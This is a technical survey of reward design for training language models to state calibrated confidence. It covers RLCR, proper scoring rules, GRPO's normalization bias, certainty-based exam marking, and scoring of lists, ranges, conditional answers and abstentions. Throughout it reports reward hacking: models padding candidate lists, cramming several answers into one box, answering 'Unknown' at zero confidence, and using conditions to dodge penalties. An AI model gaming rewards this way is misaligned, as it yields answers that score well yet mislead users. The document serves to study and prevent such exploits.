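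The comparison includes a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
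|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error of 0.03 doesn't show that the model learned anything about individual questions. A model that stated its average accuracy, 62%, for every question would also have an error near zero on this test, and its average Brier penalty would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The penalty was 0.37 under the binary reward and 0.21 under RLCR, so the model could have made most of that improvement by learning only its average accuracy. The ranking score of 0.69 is better evidence that it learned something about individual questions.

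The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the binary-trained model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and leaving the analysis out of RLCR's responses raised the error only from 0.03 to 0.09. Giving a reward of 0.5 for abstaining left the error at 0.31. This is unsurprising, since such a reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold.

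RLCR's advantage over a binary reward varied with the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with a binary reward, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with a binary reward.

In mathematics, the researchers trained only on problems with numerical answers, 15,000 in all, which reduced verifier errors. RLCR solved 72.7% of the test problems with a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the binary reward. The model's analyses were generic, however, so the researchers tried a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, in which the model imitated 500 solutions with critiques added by DeepSeek-R1.

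The warm-up lowered calibration error to 0.08 but reduced accuracy on five datasets outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors.

### How heavily to weight confidence

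Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid the exploit. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. As confidence rises, $f$ must not fall and $g$ must not rise. The two must also satisfy

$$q f'(q) + (1-q)g'(q) = 0, \qquad f(q) \ge g(q)$$

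The equation makes honesty optimal because, weighted by probability, a small exaggeration gains as much when the answer is right as it loses when the answer is wrong. The inequality ensures that a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. RLCR meets both conditions, but doubling its Brier penalty breaks the inequality. An honest model's expected reward is then $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%.

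Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several such rewards. These are the percentages of correct answers on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

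As the theory predicts, the two rewards that break the inequality did the most relative harm on hard questions. Some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the easier BigMath set, doubling the Brier penalty did no visible harm, so testing on one dataset may not reveal the exploit. Limiting the range of confidences and giving the log penalty a much smaller weight prevented the exploit.

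These rewards are closely related to the penalties for wrong answers in the previous section. Stating 70% confidence means agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstain at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the threshold rewards, with any positive weights for which the average is finite, gives a reward that meets their conditions. Giving each threshold $t$ the weight $2(1-t)$, which is larger for lower, more lenient thresholds, produces RLCR. Equal weights give $f(q) = q$ and $g(q) = q + \ln(1-q)$, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets −3.6 with equal weights, compared with −0.98 under RLCR.

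A designer can use this choice to make a model more or less cautious. In most of the experiments, rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models. But a reward could meet the conditions and still train a model poorly. With the equal-weight reward, the model solved 22.6% of the medium DeepMath problems, compared with 39.4% when it was trained only for correctness.

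### Separating confidence from reasoning

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so penalizing an inaccurate confidence also makes the model less likely to repeat the reasoning before it. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. If the model's more confident responses are more often right, training it to give right responses more often also raises its average confidence, which is already too high.

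The DCPO method computes two advantages for each response. The reasoning and answer receive the ordinary binary reward, and only the tokens that state the confidence receive a calibration reward. That reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a target, which blends the response's own correctness with the fraction of correct responses in its group.

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% of problems after ordinary GRPO, 32.8% after RLCR and 41.6% after DCPO. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, the figures were 32.0%, 26.7% and 31.4%. RLCR and DCPO both greatly reduced overconfidence. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

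In mathematics, RLCR lost accuracy only on the hardest tests. Compared with a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence, RLCR did worse on the two AIME sets but better on the other three benchmarks, and it averaged 56.5% against the GRPO model's 57.4%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, but the pattern fits RLCR's weaker incentive to be right when confidence is low.

A weakness of DCPO is that it scores confidence by distance from a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of eight responses are right, the model can't tell which, and the target is the average of the group's accuracy and the response's own score of 1 or 0. The target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The average distance is smallest when the model states 87.5%, although each response has a 75% chance of being right. Using only the group's accuracy would remove this bias, but right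 and wrong responses to a question would have the same target. In DCPO's ablation, that version had a calibration error of 0.209.

Damani and colleagues also took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but the calibration error of 0.08 and ranking score of 0.53 were both worse than RLCR's. Training confidence separately therefore preserved accuracy in both studies, but it doesn't always produce better confidence estimates.

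Other methods change when or how the model gives its confidence. CoCA, as described in *CALIBER* (2026), has the model state its confidence before the answer and, like DCPO, rewards the confidence separately. CALIBER itself has the model state its confidence both before and after the reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes CREDO, which reads the confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to a special pair of tokens. The training algorithm can adjust this confidence directly because it is not randomly sampled text. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and code.

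### Overconfidence from GRPO's division

A proper scoring rule can still produce miscalibrated confidence if the training algorithm distorts the scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies questions with random outcomes, such as whether reducing a gene's activity will strongly affect a cell. The model samples a group of responses to each question, each predicting a probability, and every response in the group is scored against the same observed outcome.

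Suppose the true probability is 70% and a group contains predictions of 60%, 70% and 80%. The table shows each prediction's advantage under the Brier score.

| Prediction | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

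The second and third columns are the advantages before division. Without division, the honest prediction has the best average. But the rewards are more spread out when the event does not happen, so their standard deviation is larger (0.114 against 0.049). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain, and 80% ends up with a higher average than the honest prediction. The distortion grows as the predictions move upward.

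Bereket and Leskovec trained models with the log score. In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, giving a calibration error of 0.239. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the error was 0.002. When they trained Qwen3-4B on results from real gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Damani et al., Tan et al. and He et al. all leave out the division.

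### Certainty-based marking in exams

Teachers have used a simpler version of these rewards since the 1990s. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006), in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, trace it to a project among physiology departments in London. For each answer, the student chooses one of three certainty levels. *Using certainty-based marking*, a user guide for the teaching software Moodle, gives the marks.

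| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The expected marks are $p$, $4p - 2$ and $9p - 6$. The first two are equal at $p = 2/3$ and the last two at $p = 4/5$, which gives the thresholds. A student who is 70% sure of an answer expects 0.7, 0.8 or 0.3 marks, so level 2 is best. All three expressions rise with $p$, so a student never gains by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

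*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) examined 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. To test reliability, Gardner-Medwin compared scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. The correlation was 0.859 with certainty-based marking and 0.814 when he counted only right answers. Certainty-based scores on one half of the questions predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the number of right answers on the first half did.

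The students had practised the scheme beforehand, and they tended to be underconfident. Gardner-Medwin raised the scores of those who had misjudged their certainty. The correction exceeded 2% on 18% of papers for underconfidence and on 3.1% for overconfidence. His reliability figures include these corrections, so they don't show how reliable the uncorrected marks were.

In a later analysis, *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, Gardner-Medwin (2013) added a small bonus or deduction for certainty to the percentage of right answers. This improved reliability as much as adding 57% more questions would have. It also addressed a complaint about how scores were presented, since under the original marks a student with 80% of answers right typically got only half the maximum.

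There is less evidence that the scheme helps students learn. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues gave 389 students certainty-based marking in one of 13 practice modules and found no effect on exam scores, though the students had little exposure to it (*Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, 2019). Of the 159 who completed a survey, 43% wanted more certainty-based marking and 33% did not. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj studied its use in a voluntary revision exam (*The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, 2022). They found that 78% of students called the marking fair, but most wanted more practice before it counted towards grades.

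Scoring certainty can also change who passes. *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)* (Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie, 2025) applied a different table of marks to 935 students' results. Of the 141 who failed on right answers alone, 34 passed under the new marks, while 85 of the 794 who had passed now failed. The study can't establish which decisions were better because it had no separate measure of competence. Rashidi and colleagues object to penalties larger than the reward for a right answer, because they think these scare students away from claiming high certainty. Under the marks in the London table, however, a smaller penalty at level 3 would lower the certainty needed to justify choosing that level.

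### What one number leaves out

A single confidence doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful, so long answers need a confidence for each claim. A model's 70% confidence in "40 minutes" may reflect uncertainty about its arithmetic or about whether the drain is open. The user can resolve the uncertainty about the drain, but only if the response mentions it. Moodle's guide advises against certainty-based marking for questions with several parts because a student may be sure of the capital of Ukraine but unsure of the capital of Belarus.

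Models also tend to use only a handful of distinct confidence values, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports for sampled confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this to the same exploration problem that kept Granite from learning to abstain, since a model that almost never writes "35%" has few chances to earn a reward for it. The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised warm-up that teaches the model to use a wide range of well-calibrated values. However, Damani and colleagues found that their RLCR model used the whole range on HotpotQA, while Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed Qwen3-8B towards the extremes in mathematics.

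Verifier errors also distort the stated confidence. If a checker rejects one in ten correct answers at random, a model that is always right scores highest by stating 90%. If the answer key is predictably wrong, the model learns to be confident in the wrong answer.

The tank question has such a key, because the key accepts 40 even though the question doesn't state that the drain is open. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model missing information should say so with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. Here RLCR rewards the guess, which is the worse response. "The problem doesn't give enough information" stated with 100% confidence earns −1, while "40" stated with 5% confidence earns about +0.10.

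## Scoring ranges, lists of candidates and conditional answers

A model that is unsure whether the answer to the tank problem is 40 or 30 minutes could list both, give a range that covers them, or explain that the time depends on the drain. Any of these can give the user more information than "40" with a stated confidence. But giving credit for them can also reward the model for covering every possibility instead of working out which one is right.

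### How graders treat a response with two answers

SimpleQA's grading rule gives no credit for a right answer that comes with a wrong one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, illustrates the rule with a question about which Dutch footballer scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, however tentative the addition. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, so it scores better than the hedged response when the scoring penalizes wrong answers.

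This strictness suits questions with a single right answer, so SimpleQA's writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where". Some ambiguous questions got through anyway. In a check of 1,000 questions, about 2.8% had faults. One faulty question was when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition. The car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015, so a response giving both years would be true, but it would presumably be marked wrong under this rule.

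*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the rule. Its grader allows a response to list several candidates if it commits to one of them, and otherwise counts the question as not attempted. The numerical keys also include acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the key is 33.7738, but the grader accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. These ranges allow for a slightly inaccurate figure, which is different from giving credit for a range in the response.

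An overly lenient grader does more damage in training. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, rewarding any response that contained the answer key as a substring. The model learned to put several answers inside one box. After training, a language-model grader instructed to penalise this marked 25.2% of responses correct, compared with 43.2% before training.

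### Why full credit for a list makes lists grow

Suppose a list earns 1 if the key is anywhere in it. Adding a candidate that has probability $p$ of being right raises the expected reward by $p$, with no penalty if it's wrong, so the highest-scoring list contains every possible candidate. Giving a reward of $1/r$ when the right answer is in position $r$ encourages the model to put likely answers first, but not to stop adding candidates. If 40 has a 70% chance of matching the key and 30 has a 25% chance, listing 40 alone earns 0.70 on average. Adding 30 in second place raises this to 0.825, and every further candidate adds a little more.

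Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained models with both rewards, neither of which discouraged long lists. When they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lists averaged 6 items with full credit and 17 with the rank-based reward. With four other starting models, the averages exceeded 700 items. The researchers suspect that these models had begun repeating themselves and become less likely to stop, so the longest lists may result as much from this failure as from optimizing the reward.

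The same exploit appears in other tasks. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that described people's emotions listed many emotion words, because synonyms carried no penalty and each new word might match the answer key. In *VLM-R1* (2025), a model that located objects in images drew redundant boxes around them. Both projects added a penalty for excess predictions.

A penalty on length can leave a lot of room for guessing. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, first rewarded a search model for the share of the key's words that appeared in its answer, and the model padded its answers with irrelevant material. They then subtracted a penalty that starts once the answer exceeds eight times the key's length, grows by 0.2 with each doubling, and is capped at 0.8. For a one-word key, eight one-word guesses incur no penalty. A list long enough to incur the maximum penalty still scores 0.2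 if it includes the key. Answers became much shorter, but the model still listed candidates within the limit.

In the end, the researchers used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge each answer right or wrong. The resulting policy scored 34.7 points higher than the one trained without a length penalty and 19.5 points higher than the one trained with it. A Qwen model of the same size also assigned these scores, which may have favoured the policy trained with such a judge.

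Word counts are also a poor way to detect this exploit. In *SanSi* (2026), answers grew from an average of 2.6 words to as many as 5.5 during training, but the additions were mostly harmless, such as the year after a film title, and the grader classed at most 0.7% of answers as hedged. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), by contrast, a model that had to name the features behind a decision learned to cite eight when only three mattered, while its explanations stayed at an ordinary length. Designers should therefore count candidates as well as words.

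### Charging for wrong candidates

Exam designers have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s. In elimination testing, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1953, students cross out the options they believe are wrong. With $n$ options, each wrong option crossed out earns $1/(n-1)$, and crossing out the right one costs 1. Crossing out an option that has probability $p$ of being right therefore earns

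$$\frac{1-p}{n-1} - p$$

on average. This is positive when $p$ is below $1/n$, so students should keep any option that is more likely than a blind guess.

*Singular Choices for Multiple Choice* (Danvy and Rasmussen, 2016) describes a less generous rule by Frandsen and Schwartzbach, which Danvy used for a decade in a first-year university course. A student who ticks $a$ of $k$ options earns $\log(k/a)$ if the right option is among them and loses $\frac{a}{k-a}\log(k/a)$ if it isn't. Ticking every option earns 0. The table compares the two rules for a question with four options, with the logarithmic marks scaled so that ticking only the right option earns 1.

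| Options kept | Elimination, right one kept | Elimination, right one lost | Logarithmic, right one kept | Logarithmic, right one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.21 | −0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | n/a | 0 | n/a |

Ticking options at random scores zero on average in every row, but the rules treat partial knowledge differently. A student might give one option a 70% chance of being correct and another 30%. Under elimination scoring, the student's expected score is 0.67 for keeping both options and 0.60 for keeping only the first. Under the logarithmic rule, keeping both scores only 0.50, so the student should keep only the first.

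Elimination scoring tends to raise average marks. With five options, a student who can't decide between two eliminates the other three and gets 0.75. Under the usual negative marking, which gives 1 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one, guessing between the two averages 0.375. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared negative marking with a version of elimination scoring designed to avoid this inflation, in the final exams of 683 medical students. Average marks were similar, and students left fewer questions blank under the adapted version. Those who answered a questionnaire preferred it and reported less stress, though only about a quarter replied.

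An open question has no fixed set of options to cross out, but a designer can let the model list several candidates and deduct $c$ for each wrong one. If the list earns 1 for containing the key, a candidate is worth listing only if its probability is above $c/(1+c)$, the same threshold as for a single answer under a penalty of $c$. With a deduction of 0.25, the threshold is 20%. If 40 is 70% likely to be correct and 30 is 25% likely, listing both earns about 0.69 on average, compared with 0.63 for 40 alone. A list of every whole number from 1 to 100 earns 1 − 0.25 × 99, or −23.75. An empty list earns 0, like an abstention.

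### A probability for each candidate

A bare list doesn't show whether the second candidate is nearly as likely as the first or a remote possibility. If the model states a probability for each one, the reward for a single stated confidence extends easily. The designer applies RLCR's formula to each candidate and adds the results:

$$R = \sum_i \left[c_i - (q_i - c_i)^2\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability stated for candidate $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that candidate is right and 0 otherwise. When exactly one candidate is right, the reward is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors.

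| Response | Key is 40 | Key is 30 | Key isn't listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at 100% | 1 | n/a | −1 |
| 40 at 70%, 30 at 30% | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| 40, 30 and two others at 25% each | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Every whole number from 1 to 100 at 1% each | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

As with a single answer, each honestly stated probability adds its square to the expected reward. A candidate with a 30% chance adds 0.09, and one with a 1% chance adds 0.0001. Listing another candidate therefore never lowers the expected reward, but very unlikely ones add almost nothing.

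Two implementation mistakes would bring the exploit back. If the program computes 1 minus the squared errors even when no candidate is right, a list of nonsense at 0% earns full marks. If it treats "40 minutes" and "two thirds of an hour" as different candidates, a model that states 70% for each earns 1.82 when the key is 40, so the program has to merge equivalent answers before scoring.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B with a related reward. The model lists a fixed number of distinct answers with a confidence for each, and its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. Averaging weakens the penalty for guessing. In a list of four answers, giving each one 25% scores 0.81 when one is right, not far below the 0.955 for putting 70% on the right answer, 30% on another and 0% on the other two.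 The fixed number of answers is the main protection against endless lists.

The table compares single-answer models trained with RLCR, which the researchers sampled three times, against models trained to give three answers at once. As in the earlier RLCR experiment, the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA. For the three-answer model, the "top answer" is the first in the list.

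| Task | Training | Correct answers per set of three | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% |
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% |

Lists included more correct answers on every task, but the model's first diagnosis became 12 percentage points less accurate. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether a doctor reads the whole list or only the first entry.

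The confidences were less reliable on HotpotQA. The three-answer model's list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time, yet its confidences tended to add up to 100%. The calibration error for its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give one answer. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit the model had before training, which persisted because the model did not explore enough alternatives during reinforcement learning. A designer could also ask the model for the probability that none of its answers is right, so that the total can reach 100% without implying that the right answer is in the list.

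In medical diagnosis, a question may have several right answers, and a key that lists only one produces false negatives. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rechecked their best-ranking model's lists on 1,149 questions for which experts had recorded all the valid answers. Under the original key, 43 lists that contained a valid answer had counted as wrong.

### Charging a range for its width

For a numerical answer, the equivalent of listing everything is a range from zero to a million. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), two statisticians, describe an interval score that charges for the width of a range and for missing the true value. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the true value $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the penalty is

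$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each minute by which the range misses the correct answer adds 10 times as much to the penalty as a minute of width.

| Range in minutes | Penalty if the key is 40 | Penalty if the key is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 40 | 0 | 100 |
| 38 to 42 | 4 | 84 |
| 30 to 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 to 50 | 20 | 20 |
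| 1 to 1,000 | 999 | 999 |

Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to 40 and a 30% chance to 30. Its expected penalty is 30 if it answers 40 alone and 10 if it gives the range from 30 to 40. If the chances are instead 95% and 5%, answering 40 alone is better because its expected penalty falls to 5. In general, the expected penalty is lowest when the model chooses a range with a 10% chance that the correct answer is below it and a 10% chance that it is above it.

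The penalty depends on the units, so it is 60 times as large for the same range in seconds as in minutes. Dividing by the key would remove the units, but it would also penalize errors less when the true value is large, which would give the model an incentive to shift its ranges downwards. For positive quantities, it is better to take natural logarithms of the endpoints and the key before scoring. "30 to 50" then has a width of 0.51 in any unit, and "1 to 1,000" has a width of 6.9.

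None of the training experiments described so far used the interval score, so its effect on a language model is uncertain. It also suits the tank problem poorly, because the range with the lowest expected penalty in the 70/30 example, 30 to 40 minutes, implies that 35 minutes is a reasonable estimate, when 35 is wrong whether the drain is open or shut.

### What a conditional answer earns when its condition is false

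In elementary logic, "if A, then X" counts as true whenever A is false. Under a reward based on that rule, a conditional answer scores 1 unless A is true and X is wrong. A model can therefore guarantee full marks by choosing a condition that can never hold, as in "If the tank is made of smoke, it fills in 7 minutes."

The alternative is to treat the answer as void. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti analysed conditional probability in terms of a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails, with all stakes returned. If a void answer earns 0, a true one earns 1 and a false one costs $L$, the expected reward is

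$$P(A)\left[p - L(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability of X given A. An impossible condition now earns 0, which is no better than saying "I don't know".

If void answers score 0, a model can avoid the penalty for errors by choosing a condition that fails whenever its answer is wrong. For example, a model that is 40% sure of its answer and faces a penalty of 3 scores −1.4 on average if it answers plainly and 0 if it abstains. Answering "If my working is correct, 40 minutes" scores 0.4 on average, because the answer is void whenever it is wrong. The model avoids the penalty without learning which questions it can answer. A similar problem arises if the designer gives 0.3 for both abstentions and void answers, since a model can then collect 0.3 on every question by attaching an absurd condition.

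Both readings also leave part of a good conditional answer unchecked. In the tank problem, the key of 40 is the answer for an open drain, so neither reading checks the response's answer for a closed one. A third approach is to write a key with both cases, give each a weight, and score every branch. In the table, each case has a weight of one half, a wrong branch loses as much credit as a right one gains, and "40" with no condition counts as an answer for both cases.

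| Response | False condition counts as true | False condition voids the branch | Weighted branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 if open, 30 if shut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 if open, 7 if shut | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 if shut | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 if the tank is made of smoke | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the weighted reward scores the careful answer above the plain "40". It equals the average reward under the void rule across both cases, so a designer could create the same incentive by keeping the void rule and randomly switching the key between 40 and 30. If the key never changes, the void rule doesn't create this incentive.

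The weights should reflect how likely each case is or how much it matters to users. If 90% of people who ask about such tanks have the drain open, "40" earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the full conditional answer earns 1. The lower an unusual case's weight, the less an answer gains by mentioning it.

### Checking each branch

To apply this reward, a designer can take four steps:

1. Decide before training whether the question really leaves something open. The person who writes the key, and not the policy, lists the possible cases and their answers. A fully specified question has only one case.
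2. Check that the condition could hold and that it changes the answer. A tank made of smoke fails the first test. "If the tap is brass" fails the second, because the time is the same for any tap with that flow.
3. Add the condition to the question and check the branch with the ordinary verifier. Once the question states that the drain is open, 40 is simply right.
4. Charge for every branch after the first, so that the model doesn't add needless ones.

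With a penalty of 0.1 for each branch after the first, the two-branch tank answer earns 0.9. Adding a branch about a brass tap lowers this to 0.8. Even a real case isn't worth including if its weight is only 0.05, because the penalty is larger than the credit it could add. The penalty also deters a model from presenting a list of guesses as conditions, such as 40 minutes for one position of the drain, 39 for the next and so on.

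The first two steps need human judgement or a language-model judge, so this reward takes more work than checking against a plain answer key. Deleting a fact from a solved problem can reduce that work. The original answer then supplies one branch, and other values of the missing fact supply the rest.

Existing datasets suggest that such questions are common. *AmbigQA* (2020), by Min and colleagues, covers 14,042 questions from a standard question-answering benchmark and pairs each interpretation of a question with its own answer. The researchers found that more than half of the benchmark's questions were ambiguous. The dataset's scoring combines the share of listed answers that are right with the share of right answers that are listed, so a list of ten answers that includes the only two right ones scores 0.33. *ConditionalQA* (2022), by Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, contains questions about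 government policy whose answers may hold only under certain conditions. Models at the time had particular difficulty identifying those conditions. These results concern evaluation and don't show what a reward for conditional answers would teach a model.

### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

The nearest training evidence is *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), which rewarded a model for explaining why it could not answer. Its unanswerable questions had a clear meaning, but no answer followed from the information given. On these, a boxed "I don't know" scored 0.3, and a follow-up that correctly identified the missing information added 0.7. A small verifier model compared the follow-up with a reference explanation. On answerable questions, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0 and "I don't know" scored −1.

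The extra 0.7 affects when the model should abstain as well as what it should write. Suppose a model isn't sure whether a question is answerable, but has a 50% chance of getting it right if it is. If the model can always name the missing fact, it should abstain when the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. If it can never name the fact, that threshold rises to 83%.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 worked examples and then trained it with GRPO on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table gives results on their own test set. The last two columns show how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions and how often they also identified what was missing.

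| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for the explanation | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No imitation stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
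| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, named the missing information on 46.5% of the unanswerable questions, and the fully trained model did so more often. The reward for the explanation accounts for only about five points of the gain. Most of the ability came from the imitation stage, without which the model learned to abstain but seldom to explain. Putting five examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's rate from 0.6% to 44.4%.

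Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true compared with the untrained model, but the version trained without unanswerable questions solved 10 percentage points more of the answerable ones. The penalty for needless abstention kept this gap from growing. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model named the missing information 63.8% of the time, but it also said "I don't know" to 36.2% of answerable questions, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

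A model can pad an explanation, just as it can pad a list of answers. A response that lists problems with the drain, the tap, the shape of the tank and the water pressure will probably include whatever the reference mentions. The researchers chose a strict verifier to limit such exploits, and responses became shorter during training, which is mildly reassuring. Their follow-up score still depends on language-model judges, both in training and in the final test.

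On the tank question, this reward would give 1 to "I don't know" followed by a note that the problem doesn't say whether the drain is open. It would give 0 to "40 if the drain is open, 30 if it is shut", which contains the same information and two correct answers, because the response doesn't abstain. None of these experiments trained a model on conditional answers with a check on each branch, so the case for weighted branches rests on arithmetic and hasn't been tested in training, where a policy could learn to exploit the scoring.

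## Scoring long answers whose claims are qualified

A biography or a medical explanation may contain thirty separate claims, and a careful writer marks the doubtful ones with words such as "probably". Such an answer has no single result to compare with an answer key. To reward it, a designer has to combine the verdicts on individual claims into one score and decide how the qualifiers should affect that score.

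### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min and colleagues set the usual procedure in 2023 with FActScore, a test for biographies. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing a single piece of information. A search retrieves passages about each claim, and a language model marks the claim as supported or unsupported. The score is the share of claims marked as supported.

Some sentences, such as advice or opinions, cannot be verified. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state, and checks them against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to a typical number for that kind of question.

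These verdicts are less reliable than a comparison with an answer key. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that a true claim gets the same mark as a false one if the search finds nothing to support it. When the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

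### A threshold for each claim

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, eight of them true. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the answer scores 0.8, and the model can raise this to 1 by keeping only its safest claim. Rewarding the number of true claims instead gives the answer a score of 8, which the model can raise by adding guesses, because false claims aren't penalized.

A better rule pays $1-t$ for a true claim and charges $t$ for a false one. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being true changes the expected reward by

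$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

so a claim is worth adding only if it is more likely than $t$. The total reward is the number of true claims minus $t$ times the number of all claims. The last column of the table uses $t = 0.6$.

| Answer | Share true | Number true | Threshold reward |
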